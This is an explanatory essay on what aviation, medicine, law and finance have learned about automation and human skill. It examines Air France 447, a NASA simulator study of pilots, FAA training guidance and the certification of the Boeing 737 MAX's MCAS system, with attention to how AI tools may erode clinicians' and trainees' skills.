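# Safety and governance lessons carried between aviation, medicine, law and finance as AI is introduced

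## How automation changes skilled work, and how the four fields are governed

Automation is the use of machines or software for work that people used to do. In skilled occupations it rarely takes over a whole job. An autopilot holds an aircraft's height and heading while two pilots remain responsible for the flight. Software marks suspicious areas on a scan, and a doctor reads it. A program scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, and a judge decides on bail. Trading systems send orders to an exchange within limits that a firm's staff set. Aviation, medicine, law and finance have all divided work between people and machines in this way for years, and in each field the division has led to accidents or injustices. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now entering all four fields. Some of it is general-purpose AI, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which people can use for many tasks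 that its developers did not specify.

The four fields have also borrowed safety practices from one another, most notably medicine from aviation. Whether a borrowed practice helps depends on what goes wrong when a machine does most of a skilled job, and on who in each field has the power to address it.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of the problem. It deals mainly with process industries, where operators keep a plant running from a control room, and takes some examples from the flight deck. The paper describes a designer who thinks the human operator is unreliable and automates as much of the job as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which are mainly watching the machine and taking over, or calling someone more experienced, when it goes wrong.

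Taking over is harder than it was before automation, because skill fades without practice. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots and corrects. After a long spell of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner, and will also struggle to tell whether a strange response comes from a fault in the plant or from his own clumsy control. He also needs more skill than usual, because he takes over when something is wrong.

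Knowledge fades too when people rarely use it, and Bainbridge held that working knowledge of a process develops only through use and feedback. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing right now. Those who controlled a process by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who takes over in a hurry doesn't have that time and decides on very little information.

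Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Laboratory studies have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where almost nothing happens. An alarm can do the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a written log does not solve this, since people can copy down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it can no longer be controlled. A deeper difficulty is that the firm installed the computer because it makes decisions faster and on more variables than a person can, so the operator cannot check them one by one. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and has no obvious standard for doing so.

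The first people to supervise an automated plant had once run it by hand and relied on that experience, which their successors would not have. Bainbridge therefore proposed a short period of manual control in each shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. Because unforeseen faults can't be simulated, she argued that training should teach general strategies rather than set responses. She called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the largest investment in operator training. For failures that unfold within seconds, she thought a human takeover would be useless and the response must be automatic and reliable. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, the process should not be built.

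Bainbridge's argument rests on small studies and experience of control rooms, not accident counts, and she did not claim that automation makes work more dangerous overall. She cited simulator research in which pilots did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit but better with manual control on a single simple task. Nearly thirty years later, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, reviewed three domains that depend heavily on technology and found that the ironies persisted. Yet airline safety has improved over the same decades. Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026), in *Flight rules for clinical AI*, a paper by eye doctors and Lufthansa flight-safety staff, say that passenger mortality has fallen by about half every decade. Both findings can be true because automation can improve how ordinary cases are handled, and nearly all cases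 are ordinary, while leaving people less prepared for rare ones.

Evidence from medicine fits this so far. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a narrative review, reports a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women in which AI-supported reading of mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. The review's evidence that reliance on AI damages performance is thinner, and comes from single studies or weak designs. A randomised trial of diagnosis from written cases bears directly on Bainbridge's point about the monitor. Doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76%, doctors without it 74%, and the model alone 92%. The model was old by 2026 standards and the cases were vignettes, but the doctors evidently could not tell when to prefer the model's answer to their own.

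Language models also break Bainbridge's rule that automatic systems should fail obviously. Ong and colleagues pointed out that a language model can give a wrong answer in the same confident prose as a right one. An automatic landing system, by contrast, has certified limits for crosswind and other conditions, and pilots are not allowed to use it outside them.

### Complacency, bias and the loss of skill

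One problem researchers have since named is *automation complacency*, which means checking a machine less than the task requires because it is usually right. The crew of Asiana Airlines Flight 214, which crashed at San Francisco in 2013, relied on the automatic throttle to hold their speed and did not realise that the settings they had chosen had stopped it from doing so. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found complacency where people were handling several tasks at once and the manual tasks competed with the automated one for their attention. Complacency is therefore less a failing of character than the word suggests, since busy people check what seems most worth checking.

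*Automation bias* is following a machine's output, or failing to act because the machine gives no alert, despite contrary evidence available to the person. A radiologist shows automation bias by passing a mammogram as clear because the software marked nothing, although the tumour is visible on the image. Parasuraman and Manzey found the bias in experts as well as novices, and training and instructions did not prevent it. In their account, bias and complacency overlap, and both are rooted in attention. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, instead tied bias to wrong advice and complacency to missing advice, so the radiologist would count as complacent. The label matters less than whether the person had contrary evidence, because a warning to "use your own judgement" can only help someone who has it.

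The usual terms for the loss of skill now come from medical education. Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025), in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, a review in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, start from "cognitive off-loading", the habit of letting a tool do part of the mental work. Off-loading rote tasks can free a learner for harder ones. Off-loading clinical reasoning can lead to automation bias, and they mention a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed wrong answers from a language model. It can also lead to *deskilling*, the loss of a skill after a machine takes it over, and to *never-skilling*, the failure to acquire a skill because a machine did the work during training. They add "mis-skilling", where a learner picks up the machine's mistakes. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) credits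 Berzin and Topol with introducing the three terms together.

In finance, *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study of deskilling among accountants who had used an automated system, not an AI one, for more than a decade. When they lost it, they found that they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The best-known evidence in medicine is a Polish study of doctors who perform colonoscopies, but its interpretation is disputed. *Deskilling dilemma* (El Tarhouny and Farghaly, 2026) defines "deskilling" both as this loss of skill and, in an older sense, as a reduction in the skill that a task requires. Bainbridge used the word in the older sense, for jobs that had shrunk to monitoring. A job can require less skill without workers losing theirs, at least for a while.

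Never-skilling would describe a junior lawyer who cannot tell when a case summary gets the law wrong because software has found and summarised every case since the first day of training. Direct evidence is scarce. The nearest that Lenharo reports is a trial by the AI company Anthropic, in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%, and the assisted engineers did worst at diagnosing errors in code. Because the quiz followed a single task, it shows that the assisted group learned less that day, but not that they would never have learned. Never-skilling is harder to detect than deskilling because the person has no earlier level of performance to compare with. Pilots and surgeons whose skills have declined can practise, but for trainees, Ong and colleagues suggest holding back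 AI tools until they have reached basic competence without them.

*Handover* is the moment when an automated system returns control or a decision to a person, as when the autopilot of Air France 447 disconnected over the Atlantic in 2009. The faded skill and missing context that Bainbridge described become a problem at that moment. Pilots have a related rule for when they no longer understand what the automation is doing. They reduce it step by step, or switch it off, and fly by hand until they understand it again, which assumes they still have the skill to do so.

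### Who is responsible in each field

The four fields differ in who suffers from a mistake, how soon anyone finds out, and which bodies are responsible for preventing the next one. The bodies below are American unless marked otherwise.

| | Aviation | Medicine | Law | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm | Passengers and crew together | The patient | The defendant, litigant or client | The firm, its clients and other traders |
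| How fast errors show | Usually seconds to hours | Minutes (a wrong dose) to years (a missed cancer) | Weeks to decades, often only on appeal | Milliseconds in trading; years for a bad loan model |
| Whether anyone can reverse them | Not after a crash | Sometimes, if found early | A court can quash a judgment but cannot return years in prison | Often, in money; exchanges can cancel some plainly erroneous trades |
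| Who licenses people | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | State medical boards | State courts and bars | Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), for brokers |
| Who approves products | FAA, partly through manufacturers' own staff | Food and Drug Administration, for medical devices and some software | No general approver; courts and agencies choose their tools | No general approver of trading software; firms test their own under supervision |
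| Who investigates failures | National Transportation Safety Board, separate from the FAA | Mostly the hospital itself; England has had a national investigator since 2017 | Appeal courts, case by case; now and then a public inquiry | The market regulators and FINRA, which also punish |

If knowledge develops through feedback, the row on speed also matters for skill. Pilots are well placed, because they know at once when they have landed badly. A doctor who misses a small growth may not find out for years, if ever, and a judge who jails a defendant before trial never learns whether that person would have returned to court. Skill in medicine and law can therefore decline unnoticed unless someone measures it, and few do. Ong and colleagues name the British screening programme for diabetic eye disease as one of the rare places that regularly test human readers. In automated trading, errors show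 at once but can do damage before anyone can intervene, so it is among the processes for which Bainbridge thought only an automatic response would work.

Aviation relies most on *approval before use*, which means a regulator or its delegate must accept evidence that a product is safe before anyone sells or operates it. Medicine requires this for some software. Law and finance mostly don't for the tools discussed here, so they depend more on *validation*, which means testing whether a model works for its intended use, with data and testers independent of its development. All four fields license individuals, and the human still holds the licence when a machine takes over part of the work. Sánchez writes that in medicine an identifiable clinician is responsible for an unaided diagnosis, while responsibility for an algorithm's output is spread across its developers, the hospital and the user.

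Investigators depend on what people tell them and what machines record. Aviation has flight recorders, and it collects reports of *near misses*, events that could have caused harm but did not. It encourages these reports through *just culture*, a policy of not punishing honest errors that people report while still punishing recklessness and intentional wrongdoing. Hospitals have no equivalent of the flight recorder, and Macrae and Stewart (2019), in *Can we import improvements from industry to healthcare?*, add that hospital procedures are less standardised, so an investigator may have no norm to measure a deviation against. In finance, the body that investigates a firm can usually also fine it, which gives the firm good reason to respond through its lawyers.

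These columns leave out much of the variation within each field. Macrae and Stewart think healthcare is better understood as perhaps twenty industries than as one. They point out that medical writing tends to use "aviation" to mean pilots, though the field also includes mechanics, designers and systems analysts. A maintenance engineer diagnoses faults, often works alone and passes jobs on to others, and so may have more in common with a family doctor than a pilot does.

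### Transfers and analogies

A *transfer* is the adoption in one field of a rule, body or practice developed in another, whereas an *analogy* is only a comparison. Ong and colleagues draw an analogy when they urge doctors to think of AI as a "digital copilot", and they say that their parallels are not a blueprint. The British health service made transfers when it adopted confidential reporting, checklists and simulation training with aviation as its model, as *The Moment of Patient Safety* recounts. An analogy can be apt or misleading, but nobody can test whether it reduced deaths. It can also do harm by itself. *Medicine and Aviation* (2018), which draws on fieldwork in intensive care units, argues that the comparison with flying can blur the understanding of medical error.

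Most writers on the subject favour transferring practices between fields with adjustments. Kapur, Parand and colleagues (2015), in *Aviation and healthcare*, concluded that medicine has much to learn from aviation in certain areas but must allow for its own needs. Powell-Dunford, Brennan and colleagues (2018), in *Mindful Application of Aviation Practices in Healthcare*, saw promise in practices that hospitals had tailored to their own setting. According to Macrae and Stewart, adapting a practice requires understanding how the work differs between the two settings, finding out which surrounding arrangements made the practice succeed, and then rebuilding it for the new setting.

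An airline's minimum equipment list, which can run to 400 pages or more, sets out whether an aircraft may leave with a given part broken, and on what conditions. A hospital could print a similar list for its operating theatres, but it would lack the system that makes the list usable. The airline's list depends on a regulator that sets the core requirements, a manufacturer that documents them, and engineers and crews who carry them out. In hospitals, by contrast, around one operation in five starts with equipment missing.

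Three questions apply to every case that follows: what failed, what rule followed, and what evidence shows that the rule worked. Accident reports and court judgments usually establish what failed, and the rule is a matter of record. Evidence that the rule worked is much harder to find, because rules tend to follow disasters that are rare even without them. If a certain kind of accident happens on average once in twenty years, a rule that did nothing would still have about a 78% chance of being followed by five years without one. Counting the people who complied, or the forms they filled in, doesn't show that a rule worked either. Hospitals adopted incident reporting widely, yet according to *Duties of Candour in Healthcare*, reviews have consistently found little evidence that it made patients safer. A practice's good record in aviation doesn't show that it will work in medicine, so a practice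 that moves between fields needs fresh evidence in the new one.

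## The loss of Air France 447 and pilots' manual flying skills

Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic early on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Search teams took 23 months to recover the flight recorders from the sea floor. The fullest account of the recorders' contents is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French authority that investigates air accidents to prevent others, not to apportion blame. Its findings only partly support the view, often expressed, that the accident proves pilots have forgotten how to fly, because the two pilots at the controls had never practised some of what they needed to do, and the cockpit gave them poor information about what was wrong.

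### From blocked sensors to a stall

An airliner measures its speed with pitot probes, small tubes that face forward and capture the pressure of the oncoming air. The A330 has three. In high cloud, ice crystals can collect inside a probe faster than its heater can clear them. The indicated speed then drops until the ice melts, usually within a minute or two. Airbus and Air France knew about the problem and had started to replace the probes with a newer model. Air France modified its first aircraft the day before Flight 447 took off.

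The captain left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes before the trouble began. The copilot who was flying had 2,936 hours of experience. The other copilot had 6,547 hours, and more than five times as many hours as his colleague on this type of aircraft, but the captain had implicitly made the less experienced copilot his deputy. The plane was cruising at 35,000 feet on autopilot, at night, near storm clouds.

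At 2:10:05 the speed readings stopped agreeing with one another, and the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic throttle. On an A330, computers translate the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. Under the usual settings, known as normal law, they prevent the pilot from raising the nose far enough to stall the aircraft. A stall happens when the angle at which the wings meet the air, called the *angle of attack*, is too steep and the wings lose much of their lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. Without reliable speeds, the computers switched to alternate law, which removes this protection and leaves the crew with a stall warning instead.

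The junior copilot took the controls. The aircraft was rolling to the right, and he moved the stick rapidly from side to side to correct it while pulling the nose up. Within about ten seconds the nose had risen to 11 degrees, and the aircraft then climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, losing speed. A stall warning sounded briefly. His colleague called out that they had lost the airspeed readings and began to read the messages on the central display. The colleague then noticed the climb and told him several times to descend. The junior copilot lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb.

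At 2:10:51 the stall warning sounded again and continued for 54 seconds. The copilot flying applied full thrust and kept pulling back. The aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet and began to fall. The captain returned roughly a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected. By then the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still up.

The stall warning then stopped because the aircraft's measured speed had fallen below 60 knots, and at such speeds the computers reject the angle-of-attack readings that trigger it. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back. At least twice, he seems to have responded by pulling the nose up again, which silenced it. None of the three pilots recognised that the aircraft had stalled. It hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, although the original fault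 had corrupted the speed displays for about a minute at most.

### Skill, training and design

The BEA described the pilot's first nose-up inputs as abrupt and excessive. In alternate law the A330 practically holds level flight by itself, so he needed to make only small corrections in roll. The BEA could explain why he first pulled back, since he was startled and his display had just shown a loss of about 300 feet. It could not establish why he kept pulling. Among its suggestions were that he was preoccupied with the roll or was acting on an earlier wish to climb above the cloud. Neither copilot called for the unreliable airspeed procedure.

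The BEA found that crews in earlier cases of lost airspeed in cruise had also not carried out the emergency manoeuvre, and that almost all of those who heard a stall warning had thought it irrelevant. Brief stall warnings like these need not endanger a flight if the pilots keep speed, pitch and thrust roughly constant. The crew of Flight 447 did not do this, but their disregard of the first warning was typical, and the BEA thought other crews might well repeat it.

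Training explains part of this. The copilots had not practised hand flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. They had practised a loss of airspeed readings in a simulator some months earlier, but the exercise produced none of the messages that filled the display on the night of the accident. They had practised stalls at around 10,000 feet, knowing that the stall warning was coming. An aircraft cruising at 35,000 feet flies much closer to the angle of attack at which the warning sounds, and low-altitude practice doesn't teach a pilot how small that margin is.

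These pilots had never learned high-altitude handling, so *never-skilling* fits better than *deskilling* here. By contrast, pilots learn the principles of stall recovery in their first hours of training. The copilots may have lost some of that skill, but the BEA had no earlier measurement to compare with. An internal Air France safety report had found that some long-haul pilots had poor piloting abilities. Long-haul flying also gives pilots little chance to practise. In the six months before the accident, the senior copilot had flown 204 hours but made only nine landings and eleven take-offs.

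The BEA also found serious faults in the displays and warnings. The computers had detected that the speeds were inconsistent but displayed no message about it. The messages listed the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, and gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which could lead pilots to think the danger was flying too fast. The flight director, a pair of crossbars on each pilot's display that show which way to steer, disappeared and came back several times. When the prolonged stall warning began, the crossbars were showing a nose-up command, and the BEA thought it likely that the pilot was following them. Another alarm had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the stall warning. Once the speed limits had vanished from the display, no dedicated visual signal backed up the stall warning, and no instrument showed the angle of attack. A330 pilots also cannot easily see how the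 other pilot is moving the side-stick.

The BEA did not rank these causes. Its broadest criticism was that aircraft makers, airlines and regulators all assumed a surprised crew would steady the aircraft, work out what had failed and then find the right procedure. On Flight 447 the crew failed at the first step, which made the others nearly impossible. Partly because of that assumption, regulators had classed the loss of airspeed readings as a "major" failure, a rating below the most severe. After the accident, test pilots from EASA, the European aviation safety agency, re-examined the failure in a simulator and confirmed the rating. This is weak reassurance, because test pilots who have come to evaluate a failure are unlikely to be startled by it.

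The equipment changed fastest. Air France had replaced all the older probes on its A330s and A340s by 11 June 2009, and EASA then issued a binding directive banning that model from those aircraft. The BEA's 41 recommendations went well beyond the probes. It asked EASA to require regular practice of stall recovery by hand, including at high altitude, and to include surprise in training. It also asked for reviews of the flight director and the stall warning, and for regulators to consider an angle-of-attack display. European law requires recipients of such recommendations to report what they are doing about them, but not to follow them. The BEA noted that the industry had also favoured hardware changes before the accident, when it studied icing events and improved the probes but did not deal with the fact that crews were not using the procedure.

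### Which skills held up in a simulator

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) examined which skills pilots may be losing. It tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator at NASA. They had an average of 17,844 flying hours, about three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route and steers the aircraft along it. A second pilot sat beside them and did routine jobs on request, but would not point out mistakes or suggest solutions.

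The hand-flying test had three conditions. In the first, the autopilot, flight director and automatic throttle flew the programmed route. In the second, the pilot flew by hand, following the flight director, while the automatic throttle managed speed. In the third, called "raw data", the pilot flew by hand from the basic instruments, without the flight director. Casner and colleagues counted an error when the pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or when the course indicator reached the end of its scale. To save time, they tested the autopilot only during the arrival, when the aircraft descends towards the airport.

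| Errors, by phase of flight | Autopilot | By hand, with flight director | By hand, raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival: course | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Arrival: speed | 4 of 48 (8%) | 11 of 48 (23%) | 7 of 48 (15%) |
| Arrival: altitude | 1 of 48 (2%) | 5 of 48 (10%) | 5 of 48 (10%) |
| Approach: alignment with runway | Not tested | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 (6%) |
| Approach: descent path | Not tested | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 (13%) |
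| Approach: speed | Not tested | 0 of 48 | 3 of 48 (6%) |
| Approach: altitude | Not tested | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Missed approach: course | Not tested | 1 of 16 (6%) | 2 of 16 (13%) |
| Missed approach: speed | Not tested | 2 of 32 (6%) | 12 of 32 (38%) |
| Missed approach: altitude | Not tested | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 (6%) |

The only statistically significant difference between conditions came during a missed approach, when the pilot abandons the landing and climbs away. The odds of a speed error were then nine times as high on raw data as with the flight director. (The paper's text reverses this comparison, but its counts are clear.) Otherwise the pilots flew fairly well by hand, although few practised. Eleven of the 16 said they at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on, but only two said they sometimes turned both off.

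The 16 pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer, using radio beacons. Almost all of them could still tune a beacon and fly to it, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what they had to do next. Four failed to descend to an altitude that they had just read aloud from the chart. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the approach, three went below the minimum altitude, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot made none of these errors. None of the 16 had been practising this kind of navigation.

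Casner and colleagues also disabled the system that alerts pilots to instrument failures, without telling the pilots, and introduced three faults. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 69% checked the other altimeters, and 75% strayed from their assigned altitude. When the heading indicator was wrong, 63% cross-checked it and 56% diagnosed the fault.

The remaining fault, which made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong, was close to the one on Flight 447. All but one of the pilots flew close enough to a stall to set off the warning, which on a 747 shakes the control column. Half of them set it off at least four times, and one set it off 13 times. Still, 14 of the 16 responded to the first warning by lowering the nose, which the Air France pilot did not do, and 15 eventually identified the problem. A shaking column may be harder to ignore than a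 spoken warning among other alarms. The pilots also knew they were in an experiment, so they had more reason than an airline crew at night to expect something to go wrong.

The pattern may be explained by an older experiment from 1971, in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become worse at recalling procedures, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations. Practised hand movements become automatic, whereas pilots have to do the mental work of flying afresh each time, and automation lets them stop doing it even while they are in the cockpit.

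Casner and colleagues asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Their minds were off the flight 20% of the time on autopilot, 12% when they flew by hand with the flight director, and 7% when they flew by hand on raw data. Designers had meant automation to free pilots to follow the progress of the flight, but some of the freed attention evidently went elsewhere. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings in the airspeed test (0.76). These figures are imprecise because there were only 16 pilots, and the 95% confidence interval for the first correlation runs from about 0.1 to 0.8. The cause is also unclear. Years of letting the computer navigate might have weakened the pilots' skills, or people who are easily distracted might navigate badly whatever aircraft they have flown.

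The larger limitation is that nobody had tested these pilots earlier in their careers, and the study had no comparison group that had flown without much automation. It therefore shows what 16 volunteers could do on one day, but not how much skill they had lost or why. Some of them may never have been good at beacon navigation under pressure. Werfelman (2015) nevertheless reported in *Use It or Lose It*, an article for the aviation industry, that extensive use of automation "causes pilots to lose proficiency" in some cognitive skills, a stronger claim than the design allows.

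Casner and colleagues warned that their encouraging result on hand flying depends on pilots having mastered the skill to begin with, and that a change in how airlines train new pilots could invalidate it. The pilots they tested had, on average, about six times as many flying hours as the junior copilot on Flight 447.

### What American airlines must do and what the FAA only recommends

In 1996, thirteen years before the accident, an FAA team reported that crews had trouble managing automation and keeping track of what their aircraft was doing. A working group of regulators, airlines and researchers updated that report in September 2013 and recommended new guidance on automation training and procedures. A further committee began issuing detailed recommendations in 2015. The FAA published the resulting guidance for airlines, *Flightpath Management*, in 2022, nine years after the working group's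 report.

The advisory circular states in its opening pages that it does not have the force of law. The FAA's 2013 and 2017 safety alerts to airlines on hand flying were also advisory. The Transportation Department's inspector general audited the FAA's oversight of the subject in 2016 but could only make recommendations.

Binding US federal regulations on training require airline pilots to practise certain manoeuvres by hand, including slow flight, recovery from a stall or an extreme attitude, flight after a loss of reliable airspeed, and departures and arrivals. American airline pilots must therefore now train for two of the problems that the crew of Flight 447 failed to handle, a stall and the loss of reliable airspeed. The requirement applies to training, mostly in simulators, and does not oblige pilots to switch off the autopilot on ordinary flights.

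In its circular, the FAA recommends that airlines permit and encourage hand flying on ordinary flights, at least occasionally for a whole departure or arrival and potentially for an entire flight. The captain should decide when conditions are suitable, considering weather, traffic and fatigue. The FAA advises against blanket rules, such as a ban on hand flying at night, and against quotas of hours unless scientific evidence supports them. It also asks airlines to support pilots on long flights with extra crew, who get fewer turns at the controls. Training should include unexpected events because pilots memorize the standard exercises.

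Much of this fits the evidence. The circular treats hand flying as mental work as well as physical control, and it attributes a pattern of errors in abnormal situations to weak cognitive skills. But an airline can most easily follow the advice by letting pilots switch off the autopilot on a quiet day and follow the flight director. That exercises the skill that held up best in the simulator. Casner and colleagues thought this was probably not enough even for instrument scanning, and it gives pilots little practice at navigation or fault diagnosis if the computers still do both.

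More training of the usual kind may not be enough either. Pilots who said their airline had them practise with puzzling instrument readings handled the three faults no better than those who said it did not. Casner and colleagues suspected that the practice covered a few familiar failures and did not prepare pilots for others. The BEA had made the same complaint about the Air France crew's exercises. Casner and colleagues also considered having pilots follow the automation more actively, but they doubted whether people can keep paying attention to a system that seldom fails.

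It is unclear whether the guidance has changed anything. The 2022 circular still described pilots as flying by hand for a small part of their time, usually only at take-off and landing. Many airlines analyse recorded flight data, which could show how long each pilot flies without the autopilot and flight director before and after a policy change. Accident figures are less suitable because stalls in cruise are rare. Even a clear drop in their number would be hard to attribute to hand flying, since probes, stall training and procedures changed over the same years.

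### The case for automation and the argument over smaller crews

The accident record gives little support for reducing automation overall. Ong and colleagues reported that passenger mortality has halved every decade, which would bring it down to one-sixteenth over four decades. Automation spread during that time, but engines, navigation, training and collision warnings also improved, so the trend cannot show how much of the gain came from the autopilot. The simulator study offers a more direct but small comparison. On the arrival, pilots made 5 errors in 144 assignments with the autopilot, 16 by hand with the flight director and 13 on raw data. Far more hand flying with passengers on board would probably mean some extra small errors in exchange for better performance in a rare emergency, and nobody has shown how much hand flying best balances the two.

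Flight 447 can itself support an argument for more automation. Normal law, the flight-control mode designed to prevent the kind of stall that destroyed the aircraft, was unavailable because it depended on speed measurements that had failed together. The aircraft left its safe range of flight less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected. Under Bainbridge's rule for failures too fast for a human to take over, the main remedy is a system that can keep the aircraft steady without its speed sensors, and pilots' practice is secondary.

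When the FAA issued its circular in November 2022, European regulators were considering much greater reliance on automation. Niles reports in *Europe Urges Automation, FAA Stresses Stick And Rudder* that EASA submitted a paper the same day to the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body for aviation. EASA asked for work on international rules that would allow large airliners to fly with smaller crews, or a single pilot, provided that safety was at least as good as it is now. The headline slightly overstates the contrast, because the FAA was advising airlines on the two-pilot aircraft they already fly, while EASA was asking what conditions a future operation would have to meet.

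On Flight 447, the senior copilot noticed the climb and told his colleague to descend, a warning that a pilot alone in the cockpit would not have had. The BEA judged his instructions imprecise but sufficient for the first moments, had his colleague fully acted on them. Supporters of smaller crews could still point out that the flight carried three qualified pilots and that having two at the controls did not prevent the crash. The two communicated poorly, and for a time it was unclear who was in charge.

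Being able to call back a resting colleague is not as safe as having a second pilot in the cockpit. The captain returned within about a minute and a half, but by then the aircraft was already falling. He had missed the events that would have explained what he saw, and his copilots could not describe them. To be as safe with one pilot in the cockpit as with two, an aircraft would have to get through the first minutes of a failure like this without depending on that pilot to diagnose it. It would have to do so even when the failure has disabled the sensors that its own protections rely on.

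## The Boeing 737 MAX and the certification of automated systems

Two almost new Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners crashed within five months of each other, killing everyone on board. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018 with 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 with 157. In both crashes, a false sensor reading caused an automatic function to keep pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to hold it up, whereas on Air France 447 the automation had disconnected and left the pilots to fly.

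Boeing had foreseen that the function might activate when it shouldn't, but its safety assessment, which the FAA accepted, assumed that pilots would recognise the problem at once and respond correctly. Approval before use therefore failed in the field that relies on it most, and aviation regulators are now working out how to apply the same process to AI.

### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX is an updated 737 with larger engines. During its design, Boeing found that these engines and their housings tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already at a high angle of attack. Boeing adjusted the aircraft's shape and added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which brought the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted.

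Boeing first designed MCAS for tight manoeuvres at higher speeds. It acted only if both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could tilt the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further for the same effect. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and removed the g-force condition, so a high angle-of-attack reading alone could now trigger MCAS. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time and did not compare their readings.

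Pilots could stop or reverse MCAS with the electric trim switches on their control wheels. If the measured angle was still too high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS tilted the stabiliser again, so a sensor stuck on a high reading could restart it indefinitely. To prevent that, pilots had to flip two cutout switches, which disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor. They then had to trim the aircraft by turning a wheel by hand.

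On the Lion Air aircraft, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right, as it had on the previous flight with a different crew. Throughout that earlier flight, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the speed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. After several MCAS activations the crew noticed the pattern, and the captain used the cutout switches to disconnect the motor. When he reconnected it, the problem came back almost at once, so he disconnected it again for the rest of the flight. After landing he told an engineer about the speed and altitude alerts and a warning light. The flight was a near miss, and the aircraft took off again with the fault still present.

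The next crew countered MCAS more than 20 times in about six minutes, then did not fully counter the last few activations. Earlier they had extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which stopped MCAS, but they had no way of knowing why because Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual.

Nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the effects of a false sensor reading and told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. In an analysis that December, which Congress published a year later, the FAA estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a design fix. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on the fix.

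On the Ethiopian flight, the left angle-of-attack reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees above the right. The captain countered two MCAS activations, the first only partly. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them to disconnect the electric trim motor. The aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling back on the controls to hold level flight. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that someone had reconnected the motor. MCAS activated again five seconds later, and the aircraft dived.

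### How one sensor passed the safety assessment

To get an airliner certified, a manufacturer lists the ways each system could fail, rates how severe the effects would be, and shows that each failure is rare enough for its rating. The rating also largely determines how strictly the manufacturer must develop the software. The targets below were common practice for years before the FAA put them into its guidance in 2024.

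| Severity | Typical effect | Target, per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths | Less than 1 in 1 billion | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; a few serious or fatal injuries | Less than 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Reduced control or redundancy, or more work for the crew | Less than 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slight reduction in safety margin | Less than 1 in 1,000 | D |
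| No safety effect | None | None | E |

Boeing rated unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major". That rating assumed that pilots would control the failure, which is otherwise catastrophic. A "catastrophic" rating would have required a failure rate 10,000 times lower. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year, the "major" target allows about 30 such failures a year, while the "catastrophic" target allows about one in 330 years. A single sensor can plausibly meet the "major" target but not the "catastrophic" one, so the design relied on pilots for much of the protection that a second sensor would otherwise have had to provide.

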